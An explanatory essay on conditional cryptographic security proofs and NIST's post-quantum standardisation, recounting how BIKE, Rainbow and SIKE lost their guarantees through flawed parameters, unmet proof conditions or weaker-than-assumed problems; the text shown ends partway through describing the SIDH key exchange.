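# Broken cryptographic guarantees and what they show about guarantees for AI agents

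## What a cryptographic security proof says and how NIST tests candidates

Cryptography is the study of ways to protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. Many modern schemes come with a mathematical proof of security, and cryptographers call them "provably secure". The phrase is easy to misread because the proof is conditional. It shows that if certain things hold, no attacker of a certain kind can do a certain thing with feasible resources. A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a property provided that stated conditions hold. Attackers have got past several guarantees without anyone finding a mistake in the proof. Researchers now want guarantees of the same form for neural networks and AI agents, and cryptographers have the longest record of proving systems secure and then seeing them attacked.

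### Encryption, key encapsulation and signatures

Older ciphers use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people have to share the key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, removes that need. Each user generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

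Public-key operations are slow, so senders mostly use them to deliver a short random key, then encrypt the data under that key with a fast conventional cipher. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) handles only the key delivery. The sender uses the receiver's public key to compute a fresh random key and a ciphertext that carries it, and the receiver uses the matching private key to recover the random key from the ciphertext.

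To make a digital signature, the holder of the private key computes a short string from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the string matches that message and that key. Phones check signatures before they install an update, and browsers check them before they trust a website. The most complete break of either encryption or signatures is key recovery, in which the attacker computes the private key and can then do whatever its owner can.

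Most public-key schemes in use rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or computing discrete logarithms, and a large quantum computer would put these schemes at risk. Conventional ciphers and hash functions (which reduce a message of any length to a short fingerprint) would be affected much less, according to *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022). Many internet protocols use public-key standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its search for quantum-resistant replacements has produced most of the schemes, proofs and breaks relevant here.

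### The security definition and the attacker model

A guarantee about a cryptographic scheme has six parts, any one of which can fail even if the other five hold: a security definition, an attacker model, a hardness assumption, a proof, a choice of parameters, and a match between the system as built and the one described in the proof.

The security definition is the exact statement of what counts as a break. Cryptographers usually write it as a game between an attacker and a referee, whom they call the challenger. For general-purpose encryption the standard game is indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, or IND-CCA2:

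1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts it likes and gets their decryptions back.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly, and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may go on asking for decryptions of anything except that one ciphertext.
5. The attacker names the message that the challenger encrypted.

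Blind guessing wins half the time, so we measure an attack by its advantage, |Pr(win) − 1/2|. The scheme meets the definition if every attacker within the permitted resources has a negligible advantage. In the KEM version, the attacker sees a ciphertext with either the key inside it or an unrelated random string, and has to tell which of the two it was given.

The game is designed to make winning as easy as possible for the attacker, who needs to learn only one bit about a message of its own choosing. A scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails immediately, because the attacker can encrypt both candidates with the public key and compare the results with the challenge. Step 4 exposes subtler faults. An attacker who can alter the challenge into a different ciphertext of a related message can win by asking for the decryption of the altered ciphertext. Real servers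 give attackers similar access when they respond differently to well-formed and malformed ciphertexts. Without the decryption queries, the game defines a weaker property, IND-CPA, which is enough when a key is used for one exchange and then discarded.

The standard security definition for signatures is existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). The attacker gets the public key and can request signatures on as many messages as it likes, choosing each based on earlier answers. It wins if it produces a valid signature on any message it never submitted, even a meaningless one.

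The attacker model lists what the attacker may see, ask for and compute. *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the security section of NIST's 2016 call for proposals, lets submitters assume an attacker who obtains at most 2^64 decryptions or signatures, and gives priority to attackers who make ordinary rather than quantum queries. A device that issued a billion signatures a second would need almost 600 years to reach 2^64. A lower limit allows a more efficient scheme. In *Call for comments* (2026), a message to its public mailing list, NIST proposed six extra parameter sets for one of its signature standards, with smaller signatures that are faster to check, on the strict condition that a key signs no more than 2^24 times (about 17 million). That may be enough for a company signing firmware, but the guarantee doesn't cover a key that signs more often.

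Both games also restrict the attacker to inputs and outputs, so the attacker cannot measure running time or power use. NIST's call treats resistance to side channels, meaning information leaked by the physical process of running a program, as desirable but outside the formal definitions.

### The hardness assumption and the proof

Security in this game rests on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. One such problem is learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev defined in 2005. Someone holds a secret list of numbers s and publishes many random lists a, each with the value b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q. Here ⟨a, s⟩ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and e is a small random error. If s = (3, 5), a = (4, 7) and q = 17, the sum is 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves a remainder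 of 13 when divided by 17, and an error of 1 makes b = 14. If there were no errors, school algebra could recover s from as many equations as there are unknowns, but with errors and long enough lists, every known method needs an infeasible amount of computation. Kyber, the KEM that NIST chose in 2022, uses a structured variant in which polynomials with 256 coefficients replace single numbers and q is 3329.

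Confidence that such a problem is hard ultimately comes from many capable people having tried to solve it and failed. Showing that the problem is NP-hard gives weaker support than it may seem to. It means that an efficient method for every instance would give an efficient method for a vast class of other problems. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, whereas a cryptographic scheme generates random ones, often with hidden structure that lets the key holder solve them. Alagic and colleagues note in the third-round report that the general problems behind schemes built on error-correcting codes and on systems of quadratic equations are NP-hard, but that this does not imply that the instances in real schemes are hard. Lattice problems, the family that includes learning with errors, have better support because theorems tie the difficulty of random instances to that of the hardest ones.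 Even so, the versions used in practical schemes fall outside the range where anyone has shown NP-hardness.

The proof then connects the problem to the game through a reduction. Suppose some program A wins the signature game. The cryptographer describes a second program, B, which takes an instance of the hard problem, disguises it as a public key, and runs A on it. B answers A's queries as the challenger would and extracts a solution to the instance from A's forgery. If A were efficient, B would be too, which contradicts the hardness assumption. Much of the ingenuity goes into making B answer signature queries convincingly without a private key.

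The conversion has a price, and the price turns the theorem into a number. In many reductions B hides its instance inside one of A's queries and profits only if A happens to build the forgery on that query. If A makes 2^40 queries, about a trillion, B guesses right once in 2^40 attempts, so that

work(B) ≈ 2^40 × work(A).

Cryptographers express work in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations an attack needs. If the problem has 128 bits of security, work(B) is at least 2^128, and therefore

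work(A) ≥ 2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88.

The proof guarantees 88 bits of security for the scheme. On a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, 2^128 operations take about ten trillion years and 2^88 take about ten years. The best known attack may still take 2^128 operations, and one that takes only 2^88 may not exist, but the theorem does not rule it out. A designer who wants 128 proved bits has to start from a problem with 168, which makes keys longer and operations slower.

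A reduction that loses little is called tight, and whether it is tight can depend on the attacker's assumed abilities. Kyber's security proofs are tight in the random oracle model, which idealises the hash function as a perfectly random one, but they are not tight if the attacker can query that function with a quantum computer. Alagic and colleagues add that further assumptions may restore tightness in the quantum case.

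### Parameters and fit

One might expect designers to choose their parameters, the sizes that fix how much work an attack needs, by starting from the proof and adding its loss. Mostly they look up the best known attack instead. The team behind BIKE, a KEM built on error-correcting codes, aimed at λ bits of security with the rule

λ ≈ t − ½ log₂ r ≈ w − log₂ r,

where r is the block length of the code, t the number of errors that the sender adds, and w the weight of a row in the secret matrix. The rule summarises the cost of the fastest known decoding attacks, and it has no term for the loss in the reduction. The proof, then, supports the claim that the decoding problem is the right thing to attack, while the actual number comes from the current state of the art in attacking it, which can change in an afternoon.

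NIST was wary of exact numbers from the start. Perlner (2016), in *NIST request for feedback on measurement of security*, explained that the levels in its draft were meant to reflect the time and money needed to break a scheme in practice. The final call defines five categories by comparison with established algorithms. An attack on a scheme in a given category must require at least as many computing resources as the matching brute-force attack on AES, the standard block cipher, or on a standard hash function.

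| Category | Attack that sets the floor | NIST's estimate, classical gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | key search on AES-128 | 2^143 |
| 2 | collision search on SHA3-256 | 2^146 |
| 3 | key search on AES-192 | 2^207 |
| 4 | collision search on SHA3-384 | 2^210 |
| 5 | key search on AES-256 | 2^272 |

The figure for AES-128 exceeds 2^128 because testing a single key takes about 2^15 elementary logic operations, or gates. For quantum attackers, the estimate depends on how long a computation can run without interruption, because the quantum search algorithm gains its speed from long serial runs. NIST estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2^170 gates divided by the number of gates that can run consecutively. If 2^40 gates can run consecutively, which would take about a year on the machines engineers then envisaged, the attack needs 2^130 gates.

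Whether a scheme belongs in its category can still be a matter of opinion. During the third round of the contest, researchers improved one of the standard attacks on lattices, and all three Kyber parameter sets fell slightly below their targets in a model that ignores the time an attacker spends fetching data from memory. NIST took the view in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (2022) that every set it planned to standardise did meet its category when memory access was modelled realistically, but it acknowledged that others might disagree about Kyber's smallest set. NIST's position is reasonable, since real attackers do have to fetch data from memory, but it makes Kyber's security level depend partly on a judgement about hardware.

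Fit gets the least attention in the mathematics, because it concerns whether the theorem applies to what people run. BIKE had a problem with fit. Almost all the KEMs that teams submitted to NIST start as schemes with only the weaker IND-CPA property, and a standard conversion, the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, makes them IND-CCA2 secure. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and rejects the ciphertext if the new one differs from it. The proof for the conversion requires that honest decryption almost never fails, with a failure rate of at most 2^−128 for a scheme that aims at 128 bits of security. Failures also matter in practice, because an attacker can use them to learn about a reused key.

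Researchers then found a class of weak BIKE keys that raised the average failure rate at the lowest security level to at least 2^−117, about two thousand times too high. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this defeated BIKE's IND-CCA2 security. The theorem about the transform still held, but it covered schemes with rarer failures than BIKE had. The BIKE team changed its decoder, and later analysis suggested that blocks about 9% longer would bring the rate low enough, but NIST preferred HQC, a rival code-based KEM whose failure estimates had remained stable. HQC's bound is heuristic because it treats certain errors as independent, though its designers support that assumption with theory and experiments.

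### A public contest in breaking

NIST issued its call in December 2016 and received 82 candidate algorithms by the November 2017 deadline. It accepted 69 as complete, posted them online and invited the public to attack them. NIST's *Evaluation Criteria* (2017) says the agency will publish its own analyses and "strongly encourages public evaluation". In January 2019, NIST advanced 26 candidates to a second round. In July 2020, it named seven finalists and eight alternates for a third.

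Proofs had a modest official role in NIST's evaluation. The call uses IND-CCA2 and EUF-CMA to state which attacks NIST would regard as relevant, but says that "submitters are not required to provide a proof of security", although NIST would consider any they offered. It explains that proofs usually depend on unproved assumptions, but can rule out common classes of attack or relate a new scheme to a problem that people have studied for longer. In the call, NIST also prefers simple designs to complicated ones and is wary of schemes that their designers have repeatedly patched after attacks.

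Attacks did more to settle the outcome. The third-round report describes them as the basis for many of NIST's decisions, above all those on GeMSS and the finalist Rainbow, two signature schemes built on quadratic equations. A key-recovery attack broke Rainbow late in the round. For the later signature contest, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) records that NIST also weighed attacks that did not break a scheme but cast doubt on an underlying assumption or showed room for improvement. Some attacks led to improvements in the schemes. In 2020, HQC's designers discarded parameter sets that allowed too many decryption failures, and Kyber's designers added noise to their smallest parameter set at the start of the third round, partly at NIST's suggestion.

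In July 2022 NIST chose four schemes to standardise: Kyber for key encapsulation, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It chose Kyber over two close rivals, NTRU and Saber, partly for speed and partly because it found Kyber's hardness assumption "marginally more convincing" than theirs. Four other key encapsulation schemes went into a fourth round. Researchers broke one of them, SIKE, almost immediately, and its designers advised people to stop using it. NIST selected HQC from the remaining three (BIKE, HQC and Classic McEliece) in March 2025.

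Three of the fifteen third-round candidates, Rainbow, GeMSS and SIKE, later suffered devastating attacks, although all fifteen had already been through more than two years of open review. This suggests that two or three years without a break is fairly weak evidence that a scheme with an unusual mathematical basis is secure. The attacks are little evidence about lattices in particular, because none of the three was among the seven lattice schemes. NIST still picked SPHINCS+, which is larger and slower than the lattice signatures, as a fallback in case lattices failed, and it wanted HQC because HQC rests on a different problem from Kyber's.

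The same worry led to a separate contest for signatures. No signature scheme remained in the fourth round, and two of the three that NIST had chosen rested on structured lattices. NIST's *Standardization of Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (2022) therefore asked mainly for schemes that did not. NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023 and accepted 40 into the first round, checking only whether the packages were complete, not whether the schemes were secure. Fourteen candidates advanced to the second round in October 2024. During that round, in December 2025, Liu (2025) wrote to the mailing list on NIST's behalf, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, to encourage further attempts to break the schemes and "to find errors in their specifications and security proofs", which shows that NIST does not treat a written proof as final.

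NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 2026) lists the remaining candidates: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. NIST expects to spend about two more years evaluating them. AI systems helped attack HAWK, a lattice scheme, in 2026.

### Where the standards stand

NIST (2024) released the first three final standards in August 2024, with new names and federal FIPS numbers. The other two selections have taken longer.

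| Standard | Scheme | Purpose | Basis | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Kyber | key encapsulation | structured lattices | final, August 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Dilithium | signatures | structured lattices | final, August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | SPHINCS+ | signatures | hash functions | final, August 2024; extra parameter sets in draft, April 2026 |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Falcon | signatures | structured lattices | still to come, August 2026 |
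| not yet named | HQC | key encapsulation | error-correcting codes | unfinished, December 2026 |

Falcon's delay is partly related to its signing procedure, which uses floating-point arithmetic, the rounded decimals of ordinary scientific computing. In 2022, NIST worried that this and the scheme's general complexity could lead to mistakes that affect security. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described a draft as "basically written, awaiting approval" and listed floating point among its special challenges. *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still referred to a "future FIPS-206" in August 2026.

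HQC matters more for the safety of the whole arrangement because it is the non-lattice backup for key exchange. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reported on 4 December that it was still unfinished. Federal agencies are under orders to move their most sensitive systems to the new algorithms, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) is intended to support that migration. Until the HQC standard appears, ML-KEM is the only finished NIST standard for post-quantum key establishment, so a breakthrough against structured lattices would leave those agencies with no approved alternative.

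## Rainbow: a security level estimated from known attacks

Rainbow is a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution to them. NIST made it one of three signature finalists in July 2020, alongside the lattice schemes Dilithium and Falcon. By the end of February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich had published an attack that recovers a secret key for the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

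### Oil, vinegar and a second layer

The public key consists of m quadratic polynomials in n variables, which together define a map P from n numbers to m numbers. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements (16 or 256 in Rainbow). The signer hashes the message to a target t, a list of m numbers, and finds an input s with P(s) = t. Anyone can check the signature by putting s into the polynomials and comparing the result with t. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve the equations P(s) = t for s.

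The signer's shortcut comes from an older scheme, Oil and Vinegar, which Jacques Patarin proposed in 1997. He divided the variables into two groups, oil and vinegar, and allowed no term that multiplies two oil variables. A toy version with one variable of each kind, modulo 7, is v² + 3vo. To reach the target 5, the signer picks v = 2, which leaves the linear equation 4 + 6o = 5, and solves it to get o = 6. A real signer picks random vinegar values, solves dozens of equations for the oil values, and starts again if there is no solution. A secret linear change of variables mixes the two groups so that outsiders cannot tell them apart.

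Beullens, in *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, gives a simpler description, in which the secret is a subspace O of the inputs on which every polynomial is zero. For any input v and any o in O,

P(v + o) = P(v) + P(o) + P′(v, o),

where P(o) = 0 and P′(v, o), defined as whatever is left over, is linear in o. Anyone who knows O can therefore sign with school algebra.

Patarin's first version had equal numbers of oil and vinegar variables, and Aviad Kipnis and Adi Shamir soon broke it with a polynomial-time attack. Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), a variant from 1999, uses more vinegar variables than oil variables, which makes the attack infeasible. Nobody has broken UOV at well-chosen sizes, but the extra variables make keys and signatures larger. In Rainbow, Ding and Schmidt tried to recover the lost efficiency by using two layers, so that the signer solves for one group of oil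 variables and then for another. The secret becomes a small subspace O₂ inside a larger one, O₁, together with a subspace W of the outputs. P is zero on O₂ and sends O₁ into W, and P′(x, y) lies in W whenever y is in O₂.

The layers weaken the Kipnis–Shamir attack, so smaller parameters looked safe, but they also add structure for attackers to look for. The smallest finalist version had 64 equations in 100 variables over the field with 16 elements, with 66-byte signatures and a 157-kilobyte public key.

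### Why NP-hardness gave no guarantee

Solving an arbitrary system of quadratic equations over a finite field is NP-hard, and researchers believe that random systems take exponential time to solve even on a quantum computer. To prove that forging Rainbow signatures is equally hard, someone would have to show how to turn any quadratic system into a Rainbow public key, so that a successful forger would also solve the original system. Nobody has done this, and Rainbow keys are unusual quadratic systems. In the smallest finalist version, all 64 polynomials of every key vanish on some 32-dimensional space, which practically never happens in a random system. For the polynomials to vanish on a given space of that dimension, 64 × 528 = 33,792 coefficients have to be zero, but choosing the space gives only 32 × 68 = 2,176 free coordinates.

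The security argument for Rainbow had two steps. The first was a standard reduction for schemes that hash a message together with a random value. It shows that an attacker who can forge signatures can also invert the public map on a random target. The second was to assume that inverting Rainbow's map is hard. Alagic and colleagues describe this in the third-round report as the assumption that Rainbow keys produce, on average, hard instances of several problems. One is solving the quadratic equations directly. Another is MinRank, in which the solver must combine given matrices into one of unusually low rank, meaning one with few independent rows. Both problems are NP-hard in general, but the equations and matrices that come from a Rainbow key have special structure.

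Rainbow's designers, like BIKE's, estimated the scheme's security level in bits from the known attacks. The estimate therefore depended on how good the published attacks were, and they had no lower bound on the work needed to break the scheme.

### The contest revives the attacks

Researchers found several attacks on Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, but after 2008 no fundamentally new attacks appeared for more than a decade. NIST's contest renewed interest in the subject. Seven of the nineteen signature schemes in the contest were multivariate, meaning they rested on systems of polynomial equations, and Rainbow was the only one of these to become a finalist.

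In 2020, Smith-Tone and Perlner, two NIST employees, showed in *Rainbow Band Separation is Better than we Thought* that one of the old attacks took less computation than people had thought. They wrote that Rainbow's parameters had until then seemed balanced so that every attack took enough computation. The Rainbow Team's *Modified Parameters of Rainbow in Response to a Refined Analysis* (2020) accepted the result and put the shortfall at 4, 6 and 9 bits for the three security levels. The team had chosen the old sizes "almost exactly according to the NIST requirement", which left no room for a small improvement in the attacks. It raised the number of variables at the lowest level from 96 to 100 and rearranged the layers at the higher ones. Ding (2020), in *Rainbow parameter update*, called the changes "minor modifications".

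The same Rainbow Team document describes a more worrying episode involving MinRank attacks. Estimates for these attacks had relied mainly on a 2008 paper that offered a proof that one method was the best. The team wrote that later work showed the proof was "completely wrong", and that a new algorithm then greatly reduced the computation needed for MinRank attacks on Rainbow. The amount needed was still above NIST's requirement. The team concluded that these developments increased its confidence in the design.

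Nguyen (2020), a practitioner who depends on cryptographers' judgement, was less sure. In *NIST's confidence in Rainbow's security ?*, posted to NIST's forum, he argued that new attacks in the next 12 to 18 months would lower confidence in Rainbow, but that finding none in so short a time could hardly raise it. Daniel Apon of NIST, speaking for himself, replied that attacks on Rainbow had long done better in experiments than theory predicted, and that the new analysis had closed the gap. This was a good reason to trust the estimates for known attacks, but it had no bearing on attacks nobody had thought of. Beullens announced two such attacks six weeks later.

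### 2020: twenty bits lost and a defence based on memory

On 26 October 2020, Beullens (2020) reported in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, a message to the forum, that the stronger of his attacks reduced the security of the three finalist versions by 20, 40 and 55 bits. The attack uses the fact that if y is in O₂, then P′(x, y) lies in W for every x. For such a y, the values of P′(x, y) at n independent choices of x form the rows of a matrix whose rank is at most the dimension of W. In the smallest version, the matrix has 64 columns but W has dimension 32. This MinRank problem had been present in every Rainbow key since 2005. Ding and Schmidt knew that MinRank attacks threatened their scheme, but they and everyone after them had looked at a different set of matrices.

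The attack lowered the estimated costs to 2^127, 2^177 and 2^226 gates, below NIST's targets of 2^143, 2^207 and 2^272. The cost still grew exponentially with the size of the parameters, so larger ones could repair the scheme. Beullens suggested a set with signatures of 71 bytes and keys of about 203 kilobytes, but he doubted whether Rainbow's remaining advantage over plain UOV justified its complexity.

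The team acknowledged the attacks on the day of the announcement and answered in detail in December. The Rainbow Team's *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020) accepts the attacks as sound but adds the work of accessing memory to the estimates. It follows another submission in counting each access to one bit in a memory of N bits as √N/2⁵ bit operations. This raised the estimates for the finalist versions to about 152, 216 and 276 bits, all above target. Kyber's designers had also relied on the work of accessing memory, and NIST later accepted their argument, but the argument did not hold up for Rainbow. Alagic and colleagues cite a later analysis that took the attack's memory use into account and still suggested that every Rainbow version missed its target security level.

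According to the response, the Rainbow Team was now more confident than before and thought it "unlikely that there will be future attacks heretofore unknown". A new attack that does limited damage is some evidence for a design, but this one also showed that researchers had missed a basic feature of the public key in fifteen years of study, and I would have given that more weight.

### 2022: a weekend on a laptop

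Sixteen months after the first two attacks, Beullens published the next one in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. It uses the fact that, for a fixed x, the map that takes y to P′(x, y) is linear and sends O₂ into W, a space of the same dimension. For roughly one x in 16 (or one in 256 over the larger field), the map sends some nonzero vector of O₂ to zero, which gives the attacker many linear equations about a secret vector in addition to the quadratic ones. For the smallest second-round version, this leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns, compared with 64 in 96 for the public key.

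An attacker who finds one vector of O₂ can remove a layer. At the lowest security level, the remaining UOV key is too small to be secure. At the higher levels, the remaining key resists known key-recovery attacks, but the attacker can still forge signatures. Beullens also combined the idea with his 2020 attack, and the combined attack takes less computation than the simple attack for all four of the larger versions. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the estimated number of gates.

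| Version | NIST's target | Best earlier attack | New simple attack | New combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round, level I | 143 | 123 | 61 | 93 |
| Second round, level III | 207 | 151 | 186 | 131 |
| Second round, level V | 272 | 191 | 246 | 164 |
| Finalist, level I | 143 | 127 | 69 | 99 |
| Finalist, level III | 207 | 177 | 160 | 157 |
| Finalist, level V | 272 | 226 | 257 | 206 |

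The 53 hours apply to the first row. A single guess of x took 3 hours and 32 minutes on the eight cores of a laptop, and a guess succeeds with probability 1/15.06, so the average is 15.06 × 3.53 ≈ 53 hours. To test the success rate, Beullens made 4,000 guesses for a key whose secret he knew. Of these, 242 succeeded, compared with about 266 expected, a difference that chance could explain. Solving the equations took only 1.1 gigabytes of memory, so counting memory use in the security estimate could not come close to restoring the lost 82 bits.

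Breaking the smallest finalist version would take about 2^8 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. Beullens judged the attack feasible with moderate resources.

### How much of Rainbow had failed

Participants in NIST's forum then argued about how much of Rainbow's security had been lost. Beullens had demonstrated a practical break only at the lowest level. Breaking the finalist level III version still required 2^157 operations, which nobody can carry out. The maintainers of liboqs, an open-source library of post-quantum schemes, removed the level I versions from release 0.7.2 onwards, according to GitLab's *oqs's Post-Quantum Signature scheme Rainbow level I parametersets broken*.

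Nguyen wanted NIST to add a warning about Rainbow as a whole to its documents on the finalists. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a co-designer of several other candidates, agreed in a message of 28 February 2022, which LIUJIN (2023) reposted with a Chinese translation in *NISTPQC论坛上DJB关于是否应对彩虹签名被Ward Beullens破解发出预警的辩述*. Bernstein thought the fall in the security estimates mattered as much as the demonstration. In 2017 the Rainbow submission had estimated that attacks on its two larger versions would take 2^217.4 and 2^275.4 operations, and the new estimates were 2^131 and 2^164. But he wanted the same rule applied to lattices. In 2010, Richard Lindner and Chris Peikert had proposed lattice schemes of dimension 256 as roughly as secure as AES-128, while by 2022 the lattice scheme Frodo used dimension 640 for that level. Bernstein asked for a clear definition of the dividing line if Rainbow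 was to get a warning and lattices were not.

He was right that the larger versions had failed by NIST's standard. All six versions in the table fall short of their targets, by 50 to 108 bits. His comparison with lattices is weaker, because the lattice candidates had already adopted larger dimensions and no one had come near a practical attack on them. The comparison does show that designers have also based lattice parameters on the best known attack.

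NIST could in principle have kept Rainbow by relabelling the finalist level III version as level I, since it still seemed strong enough for that level. But that version has 164-byte signatures and an 861-kilobyte public key, compared with 66 bytes and 157 kilobytes for the previous level I version. At those sizes, Rainbow is less efficient than UOV, an older and simpler scheme that none of the 2022 attacks seems to affect. Alagic and colleagues wrote that NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022 because it was no longer clear that a secure version could outperform UOV without significant re-engineering. Bernstein (2022) reported from a talk in March that Dustin Moody, who led NIST's project, cited the attack as a reason to keep candidates out of products until the standard was finished.

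Rainbow's parameters were the part of its guarantee that failed. The attacks need only the public key and no signatures, so they are well within the attacker model, and they break the scheme in the sense that the security definition describes. No one found a mistake in the reduction from forgery to inverting the map. Inverting the map may still be infeasible at larger sizes, but at the sizes the team chose, it was far easier than they had estimated from the attacks known at the time.

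### Oil and Vinegar after Rainbow

In June 2022 Rainbow's designers joined Beullens and Patarin to propose parameters for plain UOV, which nobody had entered in the original contest. The public keys in *UOV parameters* (Yang, 2022) range from 278 kilobytes to 2.9 megabytes. But Beullens pointed out that a signer can generate most of a key from a short seed, which shrinks one of the keys from 412 to 67 kilobytes.

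The new parameters also left little margin against a known attack. One of Beullens's two attacks from 2020 applies to UOV, and it had reduced the work needed to break an older proposal from about 2^130 multiplications to 2^95. Beullens found that it seems to beat direct forgery only when n is less than 2.5m, and the cautious recommendation in the literature was n = 3m or even 4m. In the four parameter sets of 2022, n lies between 2.5m and 2.56m. Furue (2026), in *Cryptanalysis on UOV and its Variants*, then announced a more efficient form of the attack, which lowers the estimated security of three UOV sets.

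*Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Ran, 2025) had already described a different attack that applies to them. The attack works over fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, including those with 16 and 256 elements, and the estimates of the work required don't count memory access. The security company PQShield, which keeps a public log of attacks on the signature candidates, records that the attack weakens three of UOV's four parameter sets but leaves them above the company's threshold of 128 bits. UOV has lost some of its security margin since 2022, but nobody has published a practical attack on the parameter sets now in the contest.

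UOV and three relatives, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, are among the nine schemes that NIST kept in its additional signature contest in May 2026. The relatives add structure to UOV to make the public key smaller, much as Rainbow added layers to make signatures smaller, and some of the added structure has again helped attackers. Ikematsu (2024), in *New security analysis for UOV-based signature candidates with small public key size*, showed that Beullens's MinRank attack on Rainbow also applies to MAYO, QR-UOV and VOX, a fourth relative that is no longer in the contest. Forging a signature in MAYO, QR-UOV or SNOVA amounts to solving a quadratic system with more variables than equations, and May, Ostuzzi and Ressler (2025) proposed a new algorithm for such systems. PQShield marks one MAYO parameter set as "broken" because Ran's algorithm lowers its security to about 113 bits, which is below the threshold,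 although 2^113 operations are still out of anyone's reach.

Attacks have damaged SNOVA most. Ran first listed it among the schemes his algorithm weakened, then withdrew the figure because his analysis did not apply, without changes, to SNOVA's specially structured equations. Other researchers, several of them at NIST, exploited this structure. Le, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack*, concluded that their attack broke every parameter set SNOVA had updated for the second round. For the 2026 version of this work, PQShield's log lists six sets as broken and two as only weakened. In February 2026, the SNOVA team replied in Le's forum thread, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, 2026), that it could fully restore the scheme's security "with some parameter changes". NIST advanced SNOVA to the third round three months later.

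## SIKE: a proof that rested on a weaker problem than the famous one

Larger parameters could still have made Rainbow secure, though less efficient than UOV, but they could not have secured SIKE, a key encapsulation scheme that NIST moved into its fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, two mathematicians at KU Leuven posted an attack that computes a private key from the public key alone. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports final running times of 10 minutes for the smallest version of SIKE and 3 hours 15 minutes for the largest, on a single processor core.

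Nobody found a mistake in SIKE's security proof. The proof shows that the scheme is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. That problem resembles a famous hard one but gives the attacker extra information, which turned out to be enough to solve it and break SIKE.

### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that acts as zero. You add two points by drawing the line through them, finding the third place where it meets the curve, and reflecting that point in the x-axis. Cryptographers take the coordinates from a finite field, which makes the number of points finite but leaves the addition formulas unchanged. Conventional elliptic-curve cryptography relies on it being hard to work out how many times someone has added a point to itself, a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

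SIKE relies on maps between curves instead. Moody (2013), in *Isogenies and Quantum Computing*, defines an isogeny as a non-constant map from one elliptic curve to another that uses only fractions of polynomials and respects addition, so that φ(P + Q) = φ(P) + φ(Q). For example, the formulas

X = x + 1/x, Y = y(1 − 1/x²)

take points on y² = x³ + x to points on Y² = X³ − 4X. The values x = 2 and x = 1/2 both give X = 5/2, and in general two points on the first curve go to each point on the second, so this isogeny has degree 2. It sends exactly two points to zero, namely zero itself and (0, 0). The set of points that an isogeny sends to zero determines the isogeny, so one can specify an isogeny by naming a point that generates this set.

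When isogenies are chained, their degrees multiply, so a chain of 216 isogenies of degree 2 has degree 2^216. SIKE uses a special class of curves called supersingular curves. For a given prime p there are about p/12 of them, and each has three outgoing isogenies of degree 2 and four of degree 3. The smallest version of SIKE uses p = 2^216 × 3^137 − 1, which gives a network of about 2^430 curves. Someone who sees only the two ends of a random walk through this network has no obvious way to retrace it.

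### The key exchange and its published points

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo turned such walks into a key exchange, Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), on which SIKE builds. Alice takes a secret walk of degree-2 isogenies, and Bob takes one of degree-3 isogenies. Each publishes the curve where their walk ends, then must repeat their own walk from the other's curve so that both arrive at the same place. A secret point on the starting curve determines Alice's walk, so to repeat it from Bob's curve she needs to know where Bob's isogeny sends that point.

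Jao and De Feo solved this by publishing some extra points. In the description by Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone knows the starting curve and four points on it, P_A and Q_A for Alice and P_B and Q_B for Bob.
2. Alice picks a secret number s. The point P_A + sQ_A determines her isogeny φ_A, which leads to a curve E_A. She publishes E_A, φ_A(P_B) and φ_A(Q_B).
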